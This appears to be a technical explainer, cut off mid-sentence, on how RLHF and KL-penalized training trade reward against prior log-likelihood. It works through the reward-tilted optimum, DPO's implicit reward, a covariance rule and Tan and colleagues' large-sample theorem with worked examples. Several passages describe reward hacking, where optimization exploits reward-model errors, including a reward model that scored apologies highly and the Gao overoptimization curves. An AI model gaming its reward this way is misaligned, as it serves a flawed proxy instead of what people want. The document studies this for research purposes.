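# The trade-off between reward and prior log-likelihood in text sampled from aligned language models

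## The two quantities and three ways to compare them

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Developers first train one on a very large body of mostly human writing, then adjust it so that people prefer its answers. The best-known method of adjustment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, the reward model, scores whole answers, and training shifts the language model toward answers with high scores. Anyone with a saved copy of the original model can compute the probability it assigns to the adjusted model's text.

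Every string from the adjusted model therefore has a reward and a log-likelihood under the original model. The literature calls the original model the prior and the adjusted model the aligned model. Whether reward and log-likelihood rise together or one rises as the other falls depends on which texts one compares and, less obviously, on how one counts them.

### The probability of a string

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole string is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

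Take the string "Dogs bark". Suppose the prior gives "Dogs" a probability of 0.01 as an opening, "bark" 0.2 after "Dogs", and 0.5 to the special token that ends the string there. The string has three tokens and a probability of 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001. Products like this shrink fast as text gets longer, so people take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log p(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

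The prior log-likelihood of the string "Dogs bark" is the sum −4.61 − 1.61 − 0.69 = −6.91 nats (natural-log units).

Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives the per-token figure, which is −2.30 for "Dogs bark". The two measures can rank texts in opposite orders. A six-token string in which every token has probability 0.2 has a total of −9.66, which is lower than that of "Dogs bark", but a per-token value of −1.61, which is higher. Each extra token adds a term that is zero or negative, so longer texts tend to have lower totals however ordinary their wording. Preference training tends to lengthen answers, so a fall in total log-likelihood after such training may be due only to the extra length.

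Papers report the same quantity under several names. Surprisal is the negative log-probability of a token, and perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal, so "Dogs bark" has a perplexity of 10 and the six-token string a perplexity of 5. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) rightly treats these terms as closely related transformations of one underlying measure.

Papers differ on whether they condition likelihood on the prompt. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, use the probability that a general-purpose model gives a string without a prompt. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, use the probability of a continuation given its prompt. The two can differ greatly. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, scored short stories from two families of open models,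 at first without the writing prompt. One seven-character output, "Silence", had an average surprisal of 6.2 nats per token. The opening tokens of any text have low probability when nothing before them indicates the topic, and a very short text has few later tokens to bring the average down. Nik Khah and Bahreini then put the prompt before each story and averaged over the story's tokens only.

### What a reward model measures

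A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that reads its final internal state and outputs one number for a prompt and its answer. The training data consist of pairs: two answers to the same prompt, with a mark on the one that a person preferred. To turn preferences into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

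$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to minimize $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all pairs. A pair contributes a loss of 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

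The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would not change the loss either. Preference pairs alone therefore can't establish whether a 2.0 on a cooking question is better than a 1.5 on a legal one. The constants cancel when two sets of answers respond to the same prompts, but they can distort a correlation that pools single answers across many prompts.

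Newer training on mathematics and code often uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with a checker that marks a final answer right or wrong. The reward is still one score for a whole string.

### The training objective, entropy and KL divergence

Write *p* for the prior and *q* for the aligned model. RLHF looks for the *q* that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

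The first term is the average reward of text that the aligned model itself writes. With nothing else in the objective, the best possible *q* would put all its probability on whichever strings score highest, however strange they were. The second term charges for departures from the prior. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log q(y) - \log p(y)\big]$$

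which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. To estimate it, developers sample text from the aligned model, score that text under both models and average the difference. The charge is heavy where *q* puts substantial probability on strings that *p* makes very unlikely. It is light where *q* merely drops strings that *p* would have written.

The weight β sets how much reward an extra nat of divergence must add to be worthwhile. At β = 0.1, it must add at least 0.1. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that a low β lets the model exploit errors in the reward, while a tight constraint around a mediocre starting model limits how good the result can be. The objective's exact optimum is the prior reweighted by exp(*r*/β) and normalized. In practice, the prior is usually a checkpoint that developers have already trained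 to follow instructions, rather than the raw pretrained model.

One more definition connects these pieces. The entropy of a distribution is the average of minus the log-probability it gives its own samples, $H(q) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\log q(y)]$. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many strings and low when it writes much the same thing every time. Substituting it into the definition of KL divergence gives

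$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\log p(y)] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The left side is the average prior log-likelihood of aligned text. Moving away from the prior lowers this average, while a loss of variety raises it, and training can cause both at once. An example with only three possible strings, A, B and C, shows this.

| Model | A | B | C | Entropy | KL from prior | Average prior log-likelihood |
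|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0 | −1.03 |
| Reordered model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.27 | −1.30 |
| Concentrated model | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.37 | −0.76 |

The reordered model gives the most probability to the string that is least likely under the prior, and its text has a lower average prior log-likelihood than the prior's own text. The concentrated model produces the prior's most likely string nearly every time. Its KL divergence from the prior is larger than the reordered model's, yet its text has a higher average prior log-likelihood than the prior's own text. A larger KL divergence from the prior therefore doesn't imply that a model's text is less likely under the prior.

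### Why the two quantities matter

Researchers have long used likelihood as a proxy for fluency. A model trained on human writing should give high probability to text that resembles human writing, and for years they reported perplexity as a measure of the quality of generated text. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) states that low surprisal corresponds to what a person or a model would consider natural or expected. The same belief motivated popular sampling rules that cut off improbable tokens. However, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) argued in *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation* that good text carries an amount of information close to the entropy of human language, rather than as little as possible. If reward and likelihood trade off, then either likelihood is a poor proxy for fluency in aligned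 models or high-reward text is less natural.

Distance from the prior is also used as a warning sign that training has begun to exploit the reward model. A reward model only approximates what people want, so it makes errors, and optimizing hard against it exploits those errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The problem is usually illustrated with a plot from a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains, the horizontal axis shows KL divergence from the starting model, and two curves show the scores from the reward model used in training and from a separate reference reward model. The gap between the curves measures how much the language model is exploiting quirks of the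 training reward model. Lambert notes that researchers follow KL divergence closely during training, partly because a very large value can mean a bug or a broken model.

The concentrated model above is one reason not to treat a low prior log-likelihood as the same warning sign. Repetitive text is a more practical reason. Lambert lists it among the signs that training has gone wrong, while Zenn and Geiping observe that beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, often produces repetitive sequences. A model that keeps repeating itself could be far from its prior and still produce text to which the prior assigns high probability.

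### The trade-off claim and the comparisons inside it

Tan and colleagues make their claim about corpora of *N* strings drawn independently from an aligned model. A corpus's average prior log-likelihood plus its average reward divided by β lies within a small margin of a constant, with a probability that approaches one as *N* grows. They conclude that the two averages trade off linearly. They add that sampling adaptors, which are rules such as temperature or top-*k* that alter the next-token probabilities before each draw, select a point on this trade-off. A high temperature, for instance, should give text with lower prior likelihood and higher reward. They call the result a probability–quality trade-off, since reward stands in for quality, and extend it to models trained without an explicit reward model.

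"A trade-off between average reward and average log-likelihood under the prior" can describe at least three comparisons.

Comparison (a) is between corpora sampled from the same aligned model with the same sampling setting, so they differ only by chance. For example, one corpus of 100 strings from the concentrated model might contain 93 copies of A, 4 of B and 3 of C, for an average prior log-likelihood of −0.74. Another might contain 87, 6 and 7, for an average of −0.79. The second average is lower because that corpus happened to include more strings that are less likely under the prior. Such differences shrink as the corpora grow.

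Comparison (b) keeps the aligned model and changes the sampling setting. This changes the distribution, so the difference persists however many strings one draws. At a very high temperature, the concentrated model would write A, B and C about equally often, and its average prior log-likelihood would fall from −0.76 to −1.17. Here "lower likelihood" means that the new setting moved probability toward strings that are less likely under the prior. Whether reward rises or falls depends on which strings the reward model scores highly.

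Comparison (c) compares text from the aligned model with text from the prior, both scored under the prior. It is the natural comparison for anyone who wants to know what is lost in alignment training. Here, "lower likelihood" means that training moved the model toward text that was previously improbable. By this measure, the reordered model's text is less likely than the prior's, while the concentrated model's text is more likely. The sampling setting can reverse the result. At that very high temperature, the concentrated model's text scores −1.17, below the −1.03 of text sampled from the prior at the ordinary setting. An answer to (c) is therefore incomplete without the sampling settings for both models.

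In real models, relationships of this sort can change with the level of comparison. Zenn and Geiping studied how an answer's probability relates to its correctness, using eight decoding methods and six benchmarks. Within a benchmark, more probable answers were often more likely to be correct. Changing a method's settings almost always produced more probable text, but did not reliably improve accuracy. Across repeated answers to one prompt, probability and correctness had no consistent correlation. These results do not test the claim of Tan and colleagues, because Zenn and Geiping scored text under the model that wrote it and measured correctness instead of learned reward. But they do make it risky to assume that a correlation found in one comparison holds in another.

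Tan and colleagues' main experiment mixes (a) and (b). They sampled one aligned model under 25 combinations of sampling rule and temperature, made 2,000 resampled corpora for each, and computed a single correlation over all 50,000 corpora. These differ as in (a) within a combination and as in (b) across combinations. The formal result concerns draws from a single distribution. None of the corpora came from the prior, so the experiment does not address (c), although the paper's phrase "how much likelihood we exchange for the reward" could suggest that it does.

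Separate evidence on (c) shows that the direction of the change depends on the starting point. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two model families from the raw pretrained stage through supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They scored each family's stories with the other family's pretrained model, so their measure is close to prior log-likelihood but not identical to it. After DPO, the stories were less surprising per token than the pretrained stage's stories, by 7.0% in the OLMo-2 family and 24.0% in the Zephyr family. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the reductions were already 9.2% and 24.9%. Training as a whole therefore made the writing more predictable, although the DPO step made it very slightly less so.

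## How reward reshapes the prior distribution

The RLHF objective has an exact solution for any prior and any reward, so one can calculate, without training a model, how average reward and average prior log-likelihood change with β. As β decreases, average reward can only rise, but average prior log-likelihood can rise or fall, depending on which strings have high reward.

### The optimum of KL-penalized training

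Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is

$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Both sums are averages over *q*, so they merge into one:

$$J(q) = -\beta \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is the prior with each string's probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β). These products are positive but don't sum to one. Dividing them by their total, *Z*, gives a proper distribution, the reward-tilted distribution:

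$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Putting *q\** back into the objective leaves

$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on *q*. The second is zero when *q* equals *q\** and negative otherwise, so *q\** is the only maximizer. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) works from this form and treats training as an attempt to match a target distribution. In *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, Fan (2026) gets the same answer by setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to one, which makes log(*q*/*p*) equal to *r*/β plus a constant.

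The derivation requires β to be positive and *Z* to be finite. An upper bound on the reward guarantees that *Z* is finite. *q* must also assign zero probability to any string that has zero probability under the prior, because otherwise the KL divergence would be infinite.

In the tilted distribution, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of one string over another by exp(1/β). That factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward model. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt has no effect, because it multiplies every string's weight and *Z* by the same factor. Two strings with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the prior. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and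 Courville, 2026) uses this property to distinguish this optimum from that of a training method that widens such ratios.

The last form of the objective can also be used to compare training runs. Reward minus the KL penalty falls short of its maximum by exactly β times KL(*q*‖*q\**), so *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses it as a metric. Since log *Z* is usually unknown, this metric can rank runs with the same prior, reward and β by their distance from the optimum, but it doesn't give the distance itself.

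Varying β produces a family of tilted distributions. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that this family achieves the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. If some other distribution had the same divergence as *q\** and a higher average reward, it would score higher on *J*, and *q\** would not be the maximizer. This guarantee does not extend to the trade-off between reward and prior log-likelihood, because the objective doesn't penalize low likelihood on its own.

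### The Bayesian reading

The formula for *q\** has the same form as Bayes' rule, with a prior multiplied by a weight for the evidence and then normalized. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that Bayesian inference is the right way to understand RLHF. Their reward is never positive, so exp(*r*) can be treated as a probability. If *r* is the log-probability that a string is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the tilted distribution is the prior conditioned on inoffensiveness. A string with a 0.9 chance of being inoffensive gains a factor of three over one with a 0.3 chance. At β = 1/2 these probabilities are squared, so the factor is nine, which is equivalent to conditioning on two independent judgments that the text is inoffensive.

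Conditioning on good behavior defines a target distribution *q\**, which training then has to approximate with a neural network. Minimizing KL(*q*‖*q\**) over the distributions *q* that the network can represent is a standard technique called variational inference. Korbak and colleagues value separating the target from its approximation because the reward can define the wrong target, and training can also fail to approximate a good one.

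The KL penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto the highest-scoring strings. Korbak and colleagues point out that training on reward alone would cause this collapse even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. A model that always gives the single best reply maximizes reward, but few people would want it as a model of language.

The Bayesian reading fits a learned reward model less exactly. Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero, so exp(*r*/β) isn't the probability of any particular event. Only the ratios of exp(*r*/β) between strings are meaningful, and the tilt uses only those ratios. Tan and colleagues still adopt the Bayesian reading and write the aligned distribution as *p*(*y* | *A* = +), the prior given a positive human judgment.

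### Recovering a reward from a trained model

One can also run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{q^*(y)}{p(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The first term, the implicit reward, is high for strings that alignment made more likely and low for those it made less likely. The second term is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimization on this inversion in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with *Z*, which nobody could compute, cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model's own probabilities:

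$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{q(y_w)}{p(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{q(y_l)}{p(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of $y_w$ by 2 nats and lowered that of $y_l$ by 3. The gap in implicit reward is then 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% predicted probability that people prefer $y_w$. The prediction would be the same if the log-probability of $y_w$ had fallen by 1 nat and that of $y_l$ by 6. The loss therefore doesn't directly constrain how likely $y_w$ ends up, and it can improve even while both answers become less likely.

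The inversion works for any model that gives nonzero probability to the same strings as the prior. Tan and colleagues use this to extend their result to models trained without a reward model, and call the recovered function a "secret" reward. The extension is mathematically sound, but an implicit reward of this kind describes how two distributions differ, and whether people would agree with it is a separate empirical question. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026), for example, computes an implicit reward for a model whose weights never changed, by comparing its probabilities with and without extra instructions such as "Concise" or "Formal" in the prompt. The same calculation would work for a model that someone had damaged by accident.

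### Why the KL penalty doesn't fix likelihood

Solved for the divergence, the earlier identity for average prior log-likelihood is KL(*q*‖*p*) = −*H*(*q*) − E*q*[log *p*]. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, state the identity in a discussion of how such penalties discourage a model from collapsing onto a few outputs. Substituting it into the training objective gives

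$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[r] + \beta\, H(q) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_q[\log p]$$

The KL penalty therefore favors high entropy and high expected log-likelihood under the prior, with equal weight. Gaining a nat of one and losing a nat of the other leaves the penalty unchanged, so fixing the KL divergence fixes only their sum.

The prior's own text has an average log-likelihood of −*H*(*p*). Subtracting that from the average for aligned text gives

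$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_p[\log p] = \big[H(p) - H(q)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Aligned text is on average more likely under the prior than the prior's own text exactly when alignment has lowered entropy by more than the KL divergence from the prior. In the earlier three-string table, the concentrated model's entropy fell by 0.64 nats and its KL divergence was 0.37 nats, so the average log-likelihood of its text under the prior rose by the difference, 0.27 nats. This relationship holds for any distribution *q*, whether or not training reached the optimum.

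### The covariance rule

For the tilted distributions there is a more direct way to find the direction. Let λ = 1/β, so that λ = 0 is the prior and larger values mean a stronger tilt. The log-probability of a string is then log *p*(*y*) + λ*r*(*y*) − log *Z*. As λ grows, log *Z* rises at a rate equal to the current average reward, and so

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda} \log q^*(y) = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[r]$$

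Strings with above-average reward gain probability and the rest lose it. For any quantity *f* that one can compute from a string and that doesn't itself depend on λ, the average therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{q^*}\big[f\,(r - \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[r])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_{q^*}(r, f)$$

Choosing *f* = *r* and then *f* = log *p* gives the two rates that matter here:

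$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d\lambda} = \mathrm{Var}(r), \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\log p]}{d\lambda} = \mathrm{Cov}(r, \log p)$$

Because the variance of the reward is never negative, strengthening the tilt never lowers the average reward. It lowers the average prior log-likelihood only while reward and prior log-likelihood have a negative covariance, meaning that higher-reward strings tend to be less likely under the prior. If the covariance is positive, both averages rise. The covariance is computed under the current tilted distribution, so its sign can change as the tilt strengthens.

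*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) has a closely related first-order formula. It uses log-probability under the current tilted model, while the rule above uses log-probability under the prior. The two formulas agree at λ = 0. The covariance of reward with the tilted model's log-probability equals its covariance with the prior's log-probability plus λ Var(*r*). Reward can therefore correlate positively with an aligned model's own log-probabilities and negatively with the prior's.

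In *BRAT*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state that the gain in reward is the integral of the reward's variance along the tilt, and that the KL divergence is the integral of λ times that variance, where λ is the strength of the tilt. When the tilt is weak, the variance stays near its starting value *V*, so the gain is about λ*V* and the divergence is about λ²*V*/2. The gain is therefore roughly √(2*V*·KL).

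Bai and colleagues observed that average reward grew about linearly with the square root of the KL divergence throughout RLHF training. Korbak and colleagues cited this observation in 2022 and acknowledged that the Bayesian view had yet to explain it. Tilting the prior by reward predicts this relationship wherever the variance of the reward stays roughly constant. This is only a partial explanation, since it assumes that the training run stayed close to the family of tilted distributions.

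### Four strings, one prior

In this small example, two sets of rewards move likelihood in opposite directions from the same prior. The prior gives strings A, B, C and D the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. To keep the numbers simple, the example uses base-2 logarithms, a tilt of $2^{r/\beta}$ and β = 1. One set favors the rare strings, and the other favors the common ones.

| String | Prior | log₂ *p* | Reward favoring rare strings | Tilted result | Reward favoring common strings | Tilted result |
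|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | −1 | 0 | 1/4 | 2 | 16/22 |
| B | 1/4 | −2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 4/22 |
| C | 1/8 | −3 | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/22 |
| D | 1/8 | −3 | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/22 |

With the rewards that favor rare strings, the four weights are 1/2 × 1, 1/4 × 2, 1/8 × 4 and 1/8 × 4, which all equal 1/2, so the tilted distribution is uniform. With the other rewards, the weights are 2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, and dividing them by their total of 22/8 gives the last column.

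| Reward | Average reward | Average log₂ *p* | Entropy (bits) | KL from prior (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors rare strings | 0.75 → 1.25 | −1.75 → −2.25 | 1.75 → 2.00 | 0.25 |
| Favors common strings | 1.25 → 1.64 | −1.75 → −1.36 | 1.75 → 1.19 | 0.18 |

In the first row, average reward rises by half a point and average log-likelihood falls by 0.50 bits, because entropy rises by 0.25 bits and the divergence is 0.25 bits. In the second row, both averages rise. Entropy falls by 0.56 bits and the divergence is only 0.18 bits, so log-likelihood rises by the difference, 0.39 bits (calculated from unrounded figures).

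The covariance rule gives the same numbers. In base 2, both rates have an extra factor of ln 2, about 0.69. For the rewards that favor rare strings, average reward rises by a total of 0.50 as λ goes from 0 to 1, at a rate between 0.48 and 0.51. The covariance is exactly minus the variance, so average log-likelihood falls by the same amount.

These two cases are extremes because each reward is a constant plus or minus the prior log-likelihood. The rewards that favor rare strings equal −log₂ *p* − 1, so the tilt cancels the prior. Those that favor common strings equal log₂ *p* + 3, so the tilt squares the prior. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* proves more generally that adding a multiple of the prior log-likelihood to the reward is equivalent to changing the prior's temperature. To the extent that a reward model favors text that is already likely under the prior, training against it sharpens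 the prior, even if unintentionally.

With rewards between these extremes, the direction can reverse as β changes. For example, the prior could stay the same while A has a reward of 2, D has a reward of 3, and B and C have a reward of 0.

| β | Average reward | Average log₂ *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 1.38 | −1.75 |
| 2 | 1.77 | −1.70 |
| 1 | 2.07 | −1.74 |
| 1/2 | 2.44 | −2.01 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.00 | −3.00 |

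A weak tilt takes probability from B and C and moves much of it to A, the most common string, so likelihood rises a little. Once B and C have little probability left, further gains in reward have to come from moving probability from A to D, which is a quarter as likely as A under the prior. By β = 1/2, A and D each have probability 0.49. With the same prior and the same rewards, alignment therefore raises likelihood at β = 2 and lowers it at β = 1/2.

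### When the reward is only right or wrong

When a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the tilt multiplies the weight of every correct answer by exp(1/β). The odds of a correct answer therefore rise by the same factor. If the prior is right 20% of the time, the tilted distribution is right 65% of the time at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. The relative probabilities among the correct answers stay the same as in the prior, as do those among the wrong ones.

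Prior log-likelihood then depends only on the share of correct answers, μ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[\log p] = \mu\, L_{\text{correct}} + (1-\mu)\, L_{\text{wrong}}$$

Each *L* is the average log-likelihood of the prior's answers of that kind. If the prior's correct answers average −50 nats and its wrong ones −60, moving from 20% to 65% correct raises the overall average from −58 to −53.5. Unlike in the last table, changing β can't reverse the direction of this shift. But the direction can be due to length alone. If wrong answers tend to be longer, and so less likely, training on correctness will appear to favor likely text.

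As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches the prior conditioned on the answer being correct. Dymetman calls this the filtered model and shows that, of all distributions that produce only correct answers, it is the closest to the prior in KL divergence. When β is exactly zero, the objective no longer penalizes distance from the prior, so a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that keeps the prior's full range of correct answers.

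Dymetman argues that training may not produce the filtered model in practice, even with a penalty, because a neural network can't represent every distribution. In one of his examples, five possible strings have prior probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. One candidate model is correct 93% of the time and nearly matches the filtered model's proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but assigns a probability of 0.88 to a single string. His figures imply that the second model scores better on the objective when β is below about 0.06.

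| Candidate | Correct | Entropy (nats) | KL from prior (nats) | Average prior log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the filtered model | 93% | 1.28 | 0.44 | −1.72 |
| Mostly one string | 98% | 0.50 | 1.22 | −1.73 |

The two differ greatly in variety and in divergence from the prior, but their average prior log-likelihoods are almost identical, so anyone who monitored only that average would miss the collapse.

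### Where training departs from the optimum

Developers never compute *q\** directly. They sample some answers, score them, adjust the network's weights and repeat, usually stopping well before convergence. Fan cautions that the common algorithms optimize approximations of the KL-penalized objective. The gap can be large for a single update. Zhou and colleagues took 128 mathematics problems and three base models, computed an update from 16 sampled answers per problem, and measured how well it pointed toward the tilted target. On 48 fresh answers to the same problems, the alignment was about a ninth of its value on the original 16. It was still well above chance, so the updates carried information about the reward but also heavily overfitted the sample.

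The β set in a configuration file does not always have the effect that the formula for *q\** implies. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that a correct sample estimate of the KL divergence can still give a wrong gradient. The simple log-ratio estimate gives the right gradient when developers add it to the reward. When they add it to the training loss instead, its gradient averages zero, so the penalty does not systematically pull the model toward the prior at any β. When Shah and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters this way, several runs became unstable. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for RLVR, puts a different estimate in the loss, whose gradient is also biased, although training with it was stable in their tests.

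Other runs have no KL penalty. Zhou and colleagues compare training objectives for reasoning models and list several without one, including their own. Without the penalty, the tilted distribution is not the solution to the run's optimization problem, and where the model ends up depends on its starting point, the optimizer and when training stops. Nicolicioiu and colleagues still defend using the formula, arguing that training starts at the prior and rarely converges, which typically keeps the model close to the prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) offers some support, reporting that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a threshold. But a model can be close to the prior without being on the tilted path, because many distributions share a given divergence and their average prior log-likelihoods can differ.

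One test suggests that such formulas may fit actual training runs only loosely. Earlier theoretical work derived a rule in which the change in entropy from one training step to the next depends on the covariance between token log-probabilities and advantages (rewards measured against a baseline). *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the predicted and measured changes during training and found generally small rank correlations. The paper's suggested explanation is that the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while the runs used a different optimizer. This result doesn't refute the covariance rule for β above, because that rule describes a change of β at the optimum and the entropy rule describes single weight updates. But it does mean that the sign of a covariance measured in the prior's text is weak evidence of whether a real training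 run will raise or lower likelihood.

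## The theorem about large samples and what follows from it

The theorem of Tan and colleagues keeps one aligned model fixed and increases the number of strings drawn from it, whereas varying β compares different aligned models. The proof needs only one substitution and one textbook inequality. However, the linear trade-off that they infer from the theorem doesn't follow for corpora sampled in the ordinary way.

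### The typical set and equipartition

The information content of a string $y$ is its negative log-probability under the model $q$ that generated it, $I(y) = -\log q(y)$. Its expected value under the model is the entropy $H(q)$. By the law of large numbers, the average information content of $N$ independently drawn strings approaches the entropy as $N$ grows. Information theorists call this the asymptotic equipartition property.

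The typical set contains the corpora for which the difference is smaller than a chosen margin ε:

$$\left| H(q) + \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log q(y_n) \right| < \varepsilon$$

A large sample is almost always in this set, but the single most probable corpus may lie outside it. The concentrated model in the earlier three-string table produces A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, and its entropy is 0.39 nats. Its most probable corpus of 1,000 strings is 1,000 copies of A, which has an average information content of only 0.11 nats and would occur about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts. Nearly all corpora of this size contain between 70 and 130 strings other than A, so their averages lie between 0.31 and 0.48 nats.

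A corpus can be typical even if few of its strings are. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) applies the same definition of typicality to single strings, without dividing by length. If information content follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 nats, only about 4% of strings fall within 1 nat of the entropy.

In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved that as a single text grows longer, its average surprisal per token approaches the average entropy of the next-token distributions that the model used while writing it. This target differs from text to text, whereas the target for a corpus of independent strings is the constant *H*(*q*). When Mudireddy and colleagues generated long texts with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, average surprisal stayed within two standard deviations of the target even where the writing became repetitive or ungrammatical,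 so a text can be typical of a model and still be badly written.

### Proposition 1 and its proof

Suppose the aligned model has reached the exact optimum of KL-penalized training, so that it equals the reward-tilted distribution. Then every string satisfies

$$\log q(y) = \log p(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

Let a bar denote an average over the *N* strings of a corpus. Averaging this identity and substituting it into the typical-set condition gives

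$$\left| C + \overline{\log p} + \frac{\bar r}{\beta} \right| < \varepsilon, \qquad C = H(q) - \log Z$$

The same corpora satisfy both conditions. The second merely expresses the first in terms of reward and prior log-likelihood.

The other half of the proof bounds the probability that a corpus falls outside the set. Chebyshev's inequality states that a random quantity lies at least ε from its mean with probability at most its variance divided by ε². If information content has variance *V*(*I*) across single strings, its average over *N* independent strings has variance *V*(*I*)/*N*. Therefore

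$$P\left( \left| C + \overline{\log p} + \frac{\bar r}{\beta} \right| \ge \varepsilon \right) \le \frac{V(I)}{N \varepsilon^2}$$

This is Proposition 1 in the paper by Tan and colleagues. As *N* grows, the probability that a corpus misses the band falls at least as fast as 1/*N*.

If *V*(*I*) = 400, a standard deviation of 20 nats per string, and the margin is 1 nat, the probability of a miss is at most 0.2 for a corpus of 2,000 strings and 0.002 for one of 200,000. These bounds are often loose because Chebyshev's inequality assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. If the average were normally distributed, the probability at *N* = 2,000 would be about 0.025. Narrower margins require many more strings, and guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% with a margin of 0.1 nats would take 800,000. The strings must be fresh draws from the model, because resampling a pool of 2,000 strings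 200,000 times gives an average close to the pool's, which may differ from the model's.

The margin is in nats of log-probability. Multiplying it by β converts it to units of reward, so at β = 0.1 a margin of 1 nat equals 0.1 units of reward.

The proposition treats the aligned model as a single distribution over strings. If the strings are responses to many prompts, *Z* varies by prompt. The constant then contains the average of log *Z* over prompts, and the spread of log *Z* affects the variance.

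### Why the assumptions hold for Transformers

Both the entropy and the variance of information content must be finite. This isn't guaranteed, because a language model can give positive probability to infinitely many strings, and their information content has no upper limit.

Tan and colleagues give a counterexample with a one-letter alphabet. The probability of the string of *t* copies of "a" is

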